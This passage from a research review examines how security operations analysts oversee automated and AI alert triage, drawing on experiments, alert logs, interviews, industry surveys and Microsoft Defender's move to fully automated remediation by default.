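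Detection was not significantly lower in the second group. The median participant escalated 83 percent of the real alerts in the first group and 86 percent in the second, but the averages were 78 and 69 percent. People in the second group saw only seven real alerts each, so the experiment could easily have missed a decline. The results are evidence against a collapse in detection when 86 percent of alerts are false, but they are compatible with a drop of about 20 points.

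*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) did find that attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1 percent of emails. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attack rates of 1, 5 or 20 percent, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants were 30 undergraduates who knew the study was about phishing but not how many attacks to expect. The exact size of the effect is hard to know because 300 emails contain only three attacks at the lowest rate.

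As automation removes more of the attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that get through. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". An attacker could exploit it by keeping attacks rare enough that people stop noticing them.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because 14 percent of the alerts were real even in the harder condition of the false-alarm experiment. Analysts may detect attacks fairly well at that rate but fail when the share of real alerts is closer to 1 percent. If so, analysts in a working SOC would probably catch less than the 54 percent of mislabeled attacks that Microsoft's Aware group caught. That would strengthen Bono's case against having people read every benign verdict, and it would mean that an analyst's review of a thousand closed alerts that finds no attacks is only weak evidence that there were none.

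When attacks are rare, people can also fail to learn what one looks like. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, had 38 people judge lists of 25 network events, some accompanied by an alert. In the first ten lists, threats made up 12 percent of the events for one group and 52 percent for the other. Participants had to work out for themselves what counted as a threat, and after each list they learned only how many answers they had got right and wrong. Both groups then judged a final list in which 32 percent of the events were threats. The group used to frequent threats caught 81 percent of them, while the other group caught 37 percent. The groups' false-alarm rates did not differ significantly.

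The participants' written strategies suggest why. An event was a threat if it came from an outside user and had set off an alert, but people who had seen few threats often looked for the word "malicious" in the description, an unreliable clue, and paid little attention to the alerts. They had formed the wrong idea of a threat and had too few examples to correct it.

Resolve-benign has one advantage for training. Most of the emails that reached analysts would be real attacks, so analysts would get plenty of practice at recognizing the kind the agent catches, although they would rarely see the kind it misses.

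### Other trials of AI assistance

Most other trials have measured whether AI helps analysts but have not tested what analysts do when it is wrong. In the largest, reported in *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without a tool from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI supported the project, but the association says the company had no influence over the content. On the first alert, 97 percent of conclusions were correct with the tool and 68 percent without it. On the second, the figures were 85 and 63 percent. Analysts with the tool were also 45 to 61 percent faster.

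These are large gains, but the study concerned cases in which "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It therefore could not show whether analysts would notice an attack that the AI had dismissed. Confidence is also a poor test of overreliance, although the article presents it as reassuring that people with the tool were no more confident than people without it. Those without it were just as confident despite being wrong about a third of the time.

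Work published in 2026 adds little on this question. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge alerts with four styles of AI explanation. Accuracy ranged from 65 percent with a simple display of the AI's confidence to 82 percent when participants could also open a written rationale. Novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. But every participant had the AI's recommendation for every alert, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. Rajhans also does not report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

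*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes an experiment in which some participants came to accept an AI's recommendations almost automatically, while others who had met an early error kept overriding it. This pattern is plausible, but the paper is not good evidence for it. It does not give the number of participants, any statistical tests, or any numerical results in the text. According to the paper, everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behavior, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met an error early.

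In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) find that misleading confidence scores increase missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts. The simulation assumes that analysts who see misleading scores escalate an alert only if its score is at least 70 percent, instead of the usual 50. Raising the threshold can only let more attacks through, so the result mostly follows from the assumption. The paper includes a plan for testing real people but no results from such a test. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, also leaves a comparison of analysts with and without AI help to future work.

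Moosmann and colleagues tested working analysts, but without an AI. Twelve full-time staff at a European SOC judged six cases built from alarms in their own systems and explained each decision in writing. They made the right decision 83 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or more confident analysts did not explain their decisions any more accurately. The study covered only one SOC and six cases, and people can know more than they write down. Still, it shows a weakness in trials that score only the verdict. An analyst who agrees with a correct AI may not know why it is correct, and would then struggle to notice when the next verdict is wrong but has an equally fluent justification.

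### An hour compared with months

Analysts in Microsoft's trial finished their queues in 50 to 57 minutes on average, and the false-alarm experiment also took less than an hour. Alert fatigue builds up over a much longer time, but these experiments show that people can defer to software without being fatigued first. Microsoft's Aware group missed nearly half of the mislabeled attacks in their first hour with the agent, even though they knew about one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong.

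Changes in performance within an hour are hard to interpret. Participants in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* decided faster as they went along, which could mean they were learning or tired. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its results as evidence about fatigue because the completeness of investigations fell by 29 percent between the first and second alerts without AI and by 16 percent with it. But the two alerts were about different systems, and the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly.

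Months on the job could increase or decrease analysts' deference to the software. An analyst may stop opening the folder after a long run of correct verdicts, or may start checking one kind of email carefully after a bad verdict in the second week. Experienced staff also learn which senders and systems the software tends to get wrong, which nobody could learn from 25 emails. A short trial leaves out night shifts, interruptions and the boredom of the job, and its participants know that someone is scoring their answers. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to plant errors in analysts' ordinary queues and compare how many they catch in the first week with how many they catch six months later, which none of these experiments did.

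## Alert logs and studies of analysts at work

Logs from working SOCs cover months or years of activity, which short experiments cannot. They record in detail what the software did, but much less about what analysts did with its alerts. Researchers have partly filled that gap by testing analysts on alarms from their own SOC, collecting the questions analysts asked a language model, and working in SOCs as staff.

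### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The center has more than 17,000 active users, and its SOC has nine members. The alerts date from April 2018 to July 2022 and all come from Zeek, a tool that monitors network traffic. The researchers could not see the alerts that other tools raised.

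To find out what caused the alerts, the researchers focused on the 14.4 million from December 2020 onward. They matched alerts to the SOC's reports on successful attacks and worked with two of its analysts to write rules for recognizing benign triggers.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
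| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A true attack here means one that compromised a system or did damage. Someone opening these alerts at random would need to check about 13,000 to find one connected to a true attack, compared with 57 in Axelsson's example. But if failed attempts also count, more than a quarter of the alerts were about real attacks.

The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million instead of 0.01 percent, a difference of more than 80 times. The 0.01 percent is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a typical alert is.

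The large share of benign triggers is consistent with what analysts say in interviews. About 2.7 million came from outside companies testing the center's defenses, and another 2.6 million were notices that Zeek had failed to log something. A simple filter could remove these notices, but other benign triggers took a lot of work to identify. For example, 384 internal addresses had set off scanning alerts for no obvious reason. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments or members of the SOC had set up without documenting them.

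The researchers could not account for 3.4 million alerts, even with analysts' help and far more time than anyone has on a shift. These alerts may include failed attempts, false positives, more benign triggers and attacks that the SOC missed.

### What automatic blocking left for nine people

In 2020 the center introduced the Black Hole Router, which can block the internet address behind an alert without waiting for a person. Its designers meant it to act only on patterns that strongly indicate an attack. Nearly all the attempts it blocked were scans, in which an outsider probes many machines for a way in. Among attacking addresses with enough connections to test, about two-thirds connected at the regular intervals typical of automated tools, so this traffic is a rough precedent for attacks by rogue agents.

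The router handled 44.9 percent of the alerts and left about 13,764 a day. If all nine members of the SOC worked only on these alerts for eight hours every day, they would have about 19 seconds per alert, or about 13 seconds if they took weekends off.

A proper investigation takes far longer. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper about an AI system that investigates attacks, reports that analysts at one SOC need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a single high-severity alert. At that rate, the nine analysts could investigate 216 to 432 alerts a day, at most about 3 percent of the total.

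The 19 seconds is an upper limit on the time available, and nobody measured how long the team actually spent. Analysts can also dismiss a thousand identical alerts at once. Still, the team could not have checked each alert carefully in that time, even with the router handling almost half of them.

The router also changed the mix of alerts left for analysts. The researchers used its blocks to identify failed attempts, so by definition none of the remaining alerts were failed attempts. About 57 percent were benign triggers and 43 percent were unexplained. Analysts were therefore left with the alerts that most required knowledge of the organization.

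Despite the conservative design, about 2.5 million of the alerts the router handled, or 39 percent, were benign triggers. Some came from the companies testing the center's defenses. Blocking a tester does little harm, although it may hide a weakness the test would have found. But blocking a scientist connecting from abroad could stop their work. Yang and colleagues do not report how many legitimate users lost access or how often anyone reversed a block, so we can't calculate an override rate.

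The most persistent "attacker" on the router's list, active on 573 different days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router and had not documented. The researchers had to investigate to identify it. This suggests that the SOC did not routinely review what it had blocked, though the analysts may have recognized the scanner and seen no need to document it.

### Attacks with few alerts and attacks with many

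The SOC recorded 11 true attacks between 2018 and 2022. Zeek's network alerts could not have detected four of them, so even an analyst who read every alert with full attention would have missed those four. In each, the intruder used a compromised account to steal credentials or other data, send a small number of phishing emails, or mine cryptocurrency on the center's computers. The SOC learned of two of these attacks from users and two through other channels, such as a mailing list for network administrators.

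After the cryptocurrency case, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught someone mining Bitcoin with an internal account. The rule raised a single alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total, and the SOC still found it. So a large number of alerts does not necessarily hide an important one, at least if its type is rare. All three true attacks after 2020 set off rare combinations of alerts for a single machine, so ranking alerts by rarity might help, although three attacks are too few to show how well it would work.

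The response to an attack can be slow even when it sets off many alerts. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through a username that had no password. Two minutes later the server was scanning machines outside the center, and the first alert appeared. The router blocked the intruder's own attempts to scan the center, but the compromised server kept running until 7:11, when an analyst recognized the attack and cut it off. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine set off 0.14 in a four-hour period.

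The delay fits a wider pattern in the center's records since 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most of them during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The SOC has staff on duty around the clock, but fewer at night.

### How detection rules create alert floods

The center's average fell from about 135,000 alerts a day before September 2020 to about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The later figure still includes the alerts that the router handled, so subtracting them does not explain the drop. The SOC had improved its detection rules by then. The earlier average also includes a wave of scanning in early 2018 by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Blocking an address may have prevented it from setting off more alerts later. Yang and colleagues do not separate these effects.

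What counts as one alert is a design choice. Zeek combines many scans from the same address into a single alert. When the researchers split these into one alert for each machine scanned, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Combining them saves analysts time, but the combined alert does not list the machines scanned, which an investigator may need. The center can recover the list from its connection logs, but it deletes those after two years.

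Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied how the design of detection rules affects the number of alerts. They used about 30 million alerts collected over 390 days from two customers of a commercial SOC, which reported 42 incidents to those customers in that period. About 80 percent of the rules that raised any alerts raised fewer than one a day, and a very small fraction of the rules caused most of the work.

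One noisy rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a product for running web applications. Most of its false positives involved servers that did not run ColdFusion and so could not be vulnerable. The researchers proposed a version that raises an alert only if the server grants the request. They also recommended limiting how often a rule can repeat an alert, for example to once per source per minute. They estimated that 96 percent of the rules in two widely used collections had no such limit.

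An experienced analyst at the SOC then rewrote a selection of noisy rules to follow these principles. Over 27 days of normal operation, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a reduction of 98 percent, or about 6,200 alerts a day. In a standard set of simulated attacks, both versions detected the same successful attacks. This SOC could therefore have avoided much of its alert volume without adding analysts or using AI to triage alerts.

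The 98 percent figure applies only to the rewritten rules, which the researchers chose partly because they were noisy. They also designed the new versions to skip some failed attempts, which can mean losing an early warning. In the month before the database attack in Illinois, the same address had scanned the center on five different days, and each scan raised an alert. A rule that alerted only on successful break-ins would have raised none of these alerts, though nobody seems to have acted on them.

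Simply switching off rules is riskier. Ten of the 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, the kind that SOCs often disable. The SOC believed from its contact with customers that it had missed no incidents within its scope, but the customers may not have noticed every attack either.

### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

With fewer alerts, analysts would have more time for each one, but they might still struggle to explain their verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 analysts, who had about five minutes for each of six cases. The analysts were right 83 percent of the time but could seldom say why.

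The gap between verdicts and explanations was widest in a case about software developers' network traffic. Eleven analysts correctly judged it a false alarm, but only one gave the correct reason, that a firewall rule explicitly allowed the developers' tests. Another analyst's explanation was "download Ubuntu", an operating system. This SOC considers such downloads worth investigating, so the explanation supported the opposite verdict.

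Other analysts repeated the software's output. In a case where a machine had tried to contact an attacker's server, some gave the name of the alert as their explanation or pasted in text from the SIEM. One analyst, who finished the exercise well before the time limit, wrote "action was prevented, it is OK" in one answer. The study involved no AI, so analysts can defer to software in this way even without a persuasive chatbot.

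The 83 percent is also weaker evidence of skill because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67 percent. In the two cases with real threats, the analysts gave the right verdict 19 times out of 24.

However, the grading of explanations was strict and partly subjective. In the developer case, only one answer was accepted, and one of the three graders had at first rejected it as too vague.

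These results suggest that a reviewer may find it harder to reject an AI's verdict than to approve it. A reviewer who overrides an AI has to give reasons, both in the log that the ICO recommends and to any colleague who asks. An analyst who has only a feeling that something is wrong may therefore give way to the AI's page of detailed reasoning, even if the feeling is correct.

Moosmann and colleagues did not test this, and it may be easier to find a mistake in an explanation than to write the explanation. The analysts often complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. An AI that pointed to the exact record could help them check its reasoning, but it would be less helpful if it left out the record that contradicted its verdict.

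### What analysts ask AI to do

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined how analysts used the language model GPT-4 in their daily work. The participants were 45 volunteers at eSentire, a company that runs security operations for customers. They sent 3,090 queries between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 percent of the queries were about computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?", and 22 percent asked for help with writing. Only about 4 percent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

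The researchers conclude that analysts want evidence and context from AI but prefer to make decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the analysis, presents the 4 percent figure in the same way.

This may be true, but analysts also had little reason to ask this model for a verdict. GPT-4 could not reach the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. So although it could explain an unfamiliar command, it could not check whether the employee in Chicago had ever signed in from Lisbon. An analyst happy to delegate the decision would still have had to gather the evidence first.

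When analysts asked what a command did, the model's reply often pointed out suspicious behavior, described the risks and recommended what to do next, so analysts could receive a verdict without asking for one. The 4 percent measures only how often they requested a verdict, and they may have relied on one much more often. The researchers did not systematically analyze the replies and had no data on whether analysts' final decisions were right.

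Use also varied widely among analysts. One sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. At least one analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, which suggests that this analyst was checking the answers. Two others kept using it despite apparent errors.

Analysts rely on AI for more of their work when it can investigate on its own. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at a large university's SOC that looks up evidence in the SOC's systems and drafts a report on each alert. Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts during the 14-month project, and they offered the agent to experienced colleagues for the last four months. The agent could not change anything in the SOC's systems, and an analyst still had to close each ticket.

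In more than 90 percent of the cases where analysts used the agent, they reused its output in their closing report. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time, although this figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

Reusing a correct draft is reasonable, and the analysts may have checked every line. Banstola and colleagues attribute much of the agent's popularity to evidence that was easy to verify, and during the trial they changed it to attach a screenshot of each lookup. A screenshot makes checking faster for an analyst who looks at it, but it also makes the report more convincing to a manager whether or not the analyst looked.

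eSentire's analysts used an early model that had no access to their alerts, while the university's analysts used an agent that researchers had designed to fit their routine. Neither study shows how often analysts would accept a wrong verdict, but the university's agent is closer to how defensive AI works now.

### What the logs leave out

The most important gap in these logs is that they do not record whether anyone read an alert before closing it. Each entry in the supercomputing center's data has a time, the addresses involved, the type of alert and, from 2020, whether the router handled it. The researchers worked out the reasons for the alerts afterward. The data does not show how many of the 13,764 alerts a day anyone opened, so it cannot be used to calculate the share that went uninvestigated.

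The same gap makes the database attack hard to interpret. The alert log would be the same whether an analyst saw the alerts and dismissed them or nobody looked between the first alert at 3:44 and the response at 7:11. The first could be a sign of alert fatigue, while the second would point to a shortage of staff at night.

How much time better rules would save depends on how many alerts analysts actually investigate. Teuwen and colleagues count nearly every alert that did not help detect an incident as unnecessary work, but they also cite earlier research that found SOCs investigate only a fraction of their alerts. If analysts had already learned to skip alerts from the noisiest rules, removing 167,245 alerts would have saved them little time, although it might have made the remaining alerts easier to notice.

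A SOC could learn more by recording which logs an analyst opened and which searches they ran before closing an alert. If an analyst closed an alert without opening anything, they almost certainly relied on the summary. Opening a log is weaker evidence that the analyst checked the alert, since they may only have glanced at the log.

Researchers who work alongside analysts can ask them why they trusted a result or changed their minds about a tool, whereas logs can show only that they used it more. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months with 18 security staff at a multinational company and watched them move from skepticism to regular use of language-model tools.

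However, both this team and the university team had built the tools they studied and were on hand to improve them. That probably made analysts more willing to use the tools, and perhaps more careful with them. The multinational's staff worked remotely, so the researchers observed them mainly through online meetings, shared screens and text messages. They would have had little chance to see how an analyst closed alerts alone on a night shift.

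## What analysts report in interviews and surveys

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in SOC logs. For example, a researcher can ask what an analyst means by "false positive". Interview studies are usually small, though. Industry surveys reach thousands of people and supply most of the figures that articles about alert fatigue repeat, but their questions are often vague.

### What "99% false positives" meant

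Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 21, who worked in seven SOCs. Five of the seven SOCs served outside customers, and five were in the UK. The researchers reached the interviewees through senior managers they already knew.

The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. An incident responder at another company objected to the term "false positives" because most alarms there were benign triggers. A manager at a third company gave the example of a rule that correctly reports outdated versions of Java at companies that already know they run them.

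The boundary between a benign condition and a false positive is not always clear. The same manager had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", probably a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. The researchers discuss this as a benign condition, but it seems closer to a false positive because a product name triggered the rule.

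Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 percent was mostly benign triggers. This is plausible, since benign triggers were also the largest group in the supercomputing center's logs. But people at other companies drew the distinction, and nobody classified the first analyst's alarms. The 99 percent figure also wasn't typical of the online survey. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

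A more accurate detector would remove false positives but leave the benign triggers. To dismiss those, someone has to know the organization, and analysts who served outside customers often did not. One said that some customers' network diagrams were classified, so an analyst would never see them. Another could notify customers of an attack but had no authority to shut anything down. At a third company, most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm, so they passed many alerts on to customers. A log would record that a person had handled these alerts, but the interviews show that the person sometimes lacked the information, authority or independence for a substantive review.

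In the online survey, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed with a statement that it is important to have a human in the loop when detecting possible attacks and that automated systems could not do the job alone. A respondent who agreed might have believed only one of the two claims. Only two respondents used tools based on machine learning, so most were thinking about older software.

### Why other interviewees were less troubled

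Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The researchers had expected more concern because academics often treat false positives as a fatal flaw in automatic detection.

The two studies can be reconciled because false positives can be frequent without being a major problem. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 people agreed that tools "frequently" produce false positives, but only six agreed that intrusion detection systems were inadequate, while seven disagreed.

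Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees also routinely adjusted the rules that caused false positives. One manager said the team was good at this. Another warned that they could eliminate every false positive but would then miss real attacks. How interviewees defined "false positive" may have mattered too, since someone who counts only the software's mistakes could call false positives a minor issue even if most alerts are benign triggers.

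Among those who answered a question about automation, 78 percent of managers said their SOC had too little, compared with 33 percent of analysts. One analyst complained that management cared more about automation than about the work itself and was getting lower quality as a result. Managers who decide to automate a task may therefore think more highly of the result than the analysts who have to check it.

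Analysts and their managers sometimes disagreed about the existing tools. One analyst called the SOC's automated reports ambiguous, while that analyst's manager thought they were in perfect condition. Survey results from the same SOC could therefore differ depending on who responded.

### Fewer alerts, but a similar share unaddressed

Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, has published three surveys of security staff since 2023. For Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 analysts at organizations with more than 1,000 employees. They reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, of which 67 percent went unaddressed. The latest survey, which Vectra AI (2026) announced in February, had 1,450 respondents. According to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*, they reported 2,992 alerts a day, with 63 percent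 unaddressed.

"Unaddressed" alerts may include those analysts couldn't get to, as well as those they chose to ignore. The 2023 report says both that 67 percent of alerts "are ignored" and that analysts are "unable to deal with" them. The 2024 survey's wording is clearer. Vectra AI's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools as SOC Teams Struggle* (2024) says practitioners can "realistically" deal with 38 percent of their alerts. Kimbrel (2026), in *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era*, a post on Vectra's site, likewise says respondents can deal with just over a third. The surveys seem to have asked people how much they could handle and counted the rest as unaddressed.

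Multiplying these shares by the number of alerts gives a rough idea of how many alerts teams dealt with.

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share dealt with | Alerts dealt with a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,000 analysts | 4,484 | 33% | about 1,480 |
| 2024 | 2,000 security professionals | 3,832 | 38% | about 1,460 |
| 2026 | 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and decision-makers | 2,992 | about 37% | about 1,100 |

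On these figures, the unaddressed share barely changed because teams dealt with about a quarter fewer alerts a day in 2026. If they had still dealt with 1,480 a day, the share would have fallen to about half.

One possible reason is that the remaining alerts were harder. Analysts spent 2.7 hours a day on triage in 2023 and 2.5 hours in 2026, so if teams stayed the same size, each alert they dealt with took about a quarter longer. This could have happened if organizations removed duplicates and other easy alerts. The supercomputing center's automatic blocking also left analysts with alerts that required more knowledge.

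AI may have made the count less reliable. Respondents in 2026 said AI handled an average of 17 percent of their workload. If AI closed an alert that no person opened, some respondents might have counted it as addressed, others as unaddressed, and others not at all. The survey therefore cannot show whether people reviewed more or less of the AI's work.

A duller explanation is that few people count their alerts, and many will say "about a third" whenever someone asks.

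The samples differ too much to choose between these explanations. The 2023 respondents were all analysts, while the 2026 group included leaders and decision-makers, who can view the same SOC differently. Results also differ by country. The Dutch edition of Vectra AI's 2023 survey reports 5,185 alerts a day, with 64 percent ignored, so a different mix of countries could account for much of the change from 67 to 63 percent.

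Another result suggests that the surveys are hard to compare. In 2023, 97 percent of respondents worried about missing an attack among the alerts, but in 2024 only 71 percent did. Worry is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. The 97 percent may have included people who worried occasionally, since only 46 percent said they worried every day.

### AI use outside the SOC's procedures

The 2026 survey from SANS, a security training organization, had 444 responses from practitioners and a separate set from 69 senior executives. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36 percent had built them into a defined workflow. If both percentages refer to all respondents, about 43 percent used the tools without building them into a defined workflow. In the 2025 survey, 40 percent said they used AI or machine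 learning but that it was not a defined part of their SOC operations.

Analysts who use AI informally may still use it carefully, for example by checking every answer when they ask a chatbot to explain a command. But if nobody records the AI's suggestions, the SOC cannot calculate an override rate for them, and a manager who reviews a closed alert may not know that AI contributed to the decision.

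Crowley warns that AI can produce "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". The survey shows that many SOCs have no agreed way of checking such output, but it did not measure how often analysts accept incorrect output.

When SANS asked for the single biggest barrier to using the SOC fully, practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff, at 14 percent, so at most 14 percent can have named too many alerts. Executives most often named a lack of visibility across the organization, at 24 percent. This fits the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, in which low visibility was the most common issue.

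These answers are consistent with Vectra's finding that 97 percent of analysts worried about missing an attack, because an analyst can have that worry and still consider the lack of skilled colleagues a bigger problem. But SANS respondents had to choose, so their answers better show how alert volume compares with a SOC's other problems.

Executives were also more likely than practitioners to say that management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff (59 percent versus 32 percent). Many industry surveys draw most of their responses from people in charge. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), only 8 percent of the 1,540 respondents were security operators, analysts or incident responders. If respondents to such a survey are asked whether staff check AI verdicts, most will be describing other people's work.

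### Preferences for all-human or all-machine work

In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) asked 720 analysts whether people or automation should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. Analysts preferred that either people or automation handle a task entirely, and had little desire for a mix of the two.

An approval step, such as the choice between Block and Ignore in Microsoft's sample playbook, is one of those arrangements. An administrator who would rather leave the whole task to the software has little reason to study the details before clicking. Administrators who prefer to do the whole task themselves may investigate from the beginning, which is a real check but saves little time. If many requests arrive each day, they will be under pressure to click without studying the details too.

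Whether analysts' views on automation vary by task or by person also matters for oversight. If the same analysts want software to reset passwords and people to investigate intrusions, a SOC could divide the work that way and need fewer approvals. If analysts disagree about whether to automate a given task, the same approval request could get careful attention on one shift and almost none on the next.

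Analysts' behavior is less clear-cut than their stated preferences. At both eSentire and the university SOC, people and software shared the work, and analysts chose to use the tool. They may object less to sharing work with software in general than to an arrangement where the software does the interesting part and a person takes responsibility for the result.

Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts will accept it. The advice is sensible, but a gradual change could leave a SOC with more of the shared arrangements that analysts dislike for a while. Analysts might then welcome the removal of approval steps because they dislike them, whether or not the software is ready to act alone.

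### How reliable the industry's figures are

Chuvakin (2024), who works on security at Google Cloud, collected statistics on alert fatigue with the help of an AI agent for *Anton's Alert Fatigue* and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". Two of the seven statistics in the post look like separate findings but come from Vectra's 2023 and 2024 surveys.

Some of the statistics are hard to reconcile. In one, 78 percent of security professionals say an alert takes ten minutes or more to investigate. At ten minutes each, the 1,480 alerts that Vectra's respondents dealt with each day in 2023 would take about 247 hours. Analysts spend 2.7 hours a day on triage, so a team would need about 91 of them. Yet *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) describes a typical SOC as having ten full-time staff, who would have about 66 seconds for each alert. Either "dealing with" an alert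 often means something much quicker than investigating it, or a few very large SOCs dominate the averages.

Large organizations probably raise Vectra's figures. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, found that the median organization received only about 100 alerts a day. Prophet Security, which also sells AI for SOCs, produced the survey. This median and Vectra's average of 2,992 could both be correct, but they describe very different workloads. A team with 100 alerts a day could plausibly look at all of them.

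Estimates of how many alerts go unhandled also vary. IBM reported a March 2023 survey in which SOC staff got to only about half of the alerts they were supposed to review, while Vectra's survey that spring found they could deal with a third. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* cites a 2026 figure from Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that 42 percent of alerts go "uninvestigated", alongside Vectra's own figure of 63 percent "unaddressed". Neither term distinguishes alerts nobody had time to open from those analysts closed in bulk, deliberately skipped or left to software.

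Many of the organizations behind these surveys sell remedies for the problems they report. Vectra reports the 63 percent on a page where it also says its product can reduce alert noise by up to 99 percent. SANS, which found a shortage of skilled staff, sells training, and Chuvakin's employer sells security software. A commercial interest can affect which questions an organization asks and how it describes the answers, but it does not make the figures false.

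Vectra estimates that manual triage costs US organizations $3.3 billion a year. The estimate counts 83 percent of analysts' triage time as the cost, because respondents said that 83 percent of alerts were false positives. Vectra calls the same alerts "benign" in a footnote, so the figure may include benign triggers. The estimate also treats all time spent on harmless alerts as a loss, although an analyst often cannot know that an alert is harmless without looking at it.

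Chuvakin distinguishes false alerts, benign alerts, alerts that are hard to triage, and alerts that are too numerous for the team. A SOC can fix false alerts by repairing its rules, but it may need more staff if it gets too many good alerts. Asking analysts in a survey only whether they feel overwhelmed doesn't show which of these problems they have.

Deference to software is hard to measure even with a well-designed survey, because an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict usually believes it is right. Many of the analysts in Microsoft's trial who agreed that a mislabeled attack was harmless could honestly have said that they checked the agent's work. A similar problem affects one of Chuvakin's statistics, that 55 percent of security teams report missing critical alerts, because teams can report only the misses they later discovered.

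Analysts who knowingly approve verdicts without reading the evidence have good reasons not to say so, especially if a manager arranged the interview. Some organizations asked to see Alahmadi and colleagues' survey questions before passing them on to staff. Complaining about too many alerts is safer and may help a team get more staff or better tools. Surveys are therefore likely to detect overload more readily than rubber-stamping. Researchers could learn more by asking analysts which records they opened for their last ten closed alerts, then comparing the answers with the SOC's logs.

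## How approval moved from before an automated action to after it

Interviews and surveys are poor at detecting rubber-stamping, but product documents can show whether the software waits for a person's approval before acting. Microsoft's security products now wait much less often than they once did, mostly because Microsoft changed the default settings.

SOAR playbooks commonly gather evidence automatically, then wait for a person's decision before containment, as Microsoft's sample playbook does with its Block and Ignore buttons. Unlike looking up an IP address, disabling an account can stop someone from working.

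An engineer at the SOC decides where a playbook pauses for approval. When a vendor builds the response into its product, the vendor chooses the default, which applies unless the customer changes it.

### A new default in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint watches an organization's computers for attacks. When it raises an alert, it automatically investigates the affected computer, inspecting its files, its system settings and the programs running on it. It gives each item a verdict of malicious, suspicious or clean. For each malicious item, it creates a remediation action to remove or contain it.

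At first, every remediation action waited for a person's approval by default. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, the default became full automation for organizations that set up the product on or after August 16, 2020, so the software acts immediately. Microsoft announced in a post on its blog, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), that existing customers who used preview features would get the same default on February 16, 2021. Customers could switch back, and Microsoft did not change automation levels that security teams had set for device groups.

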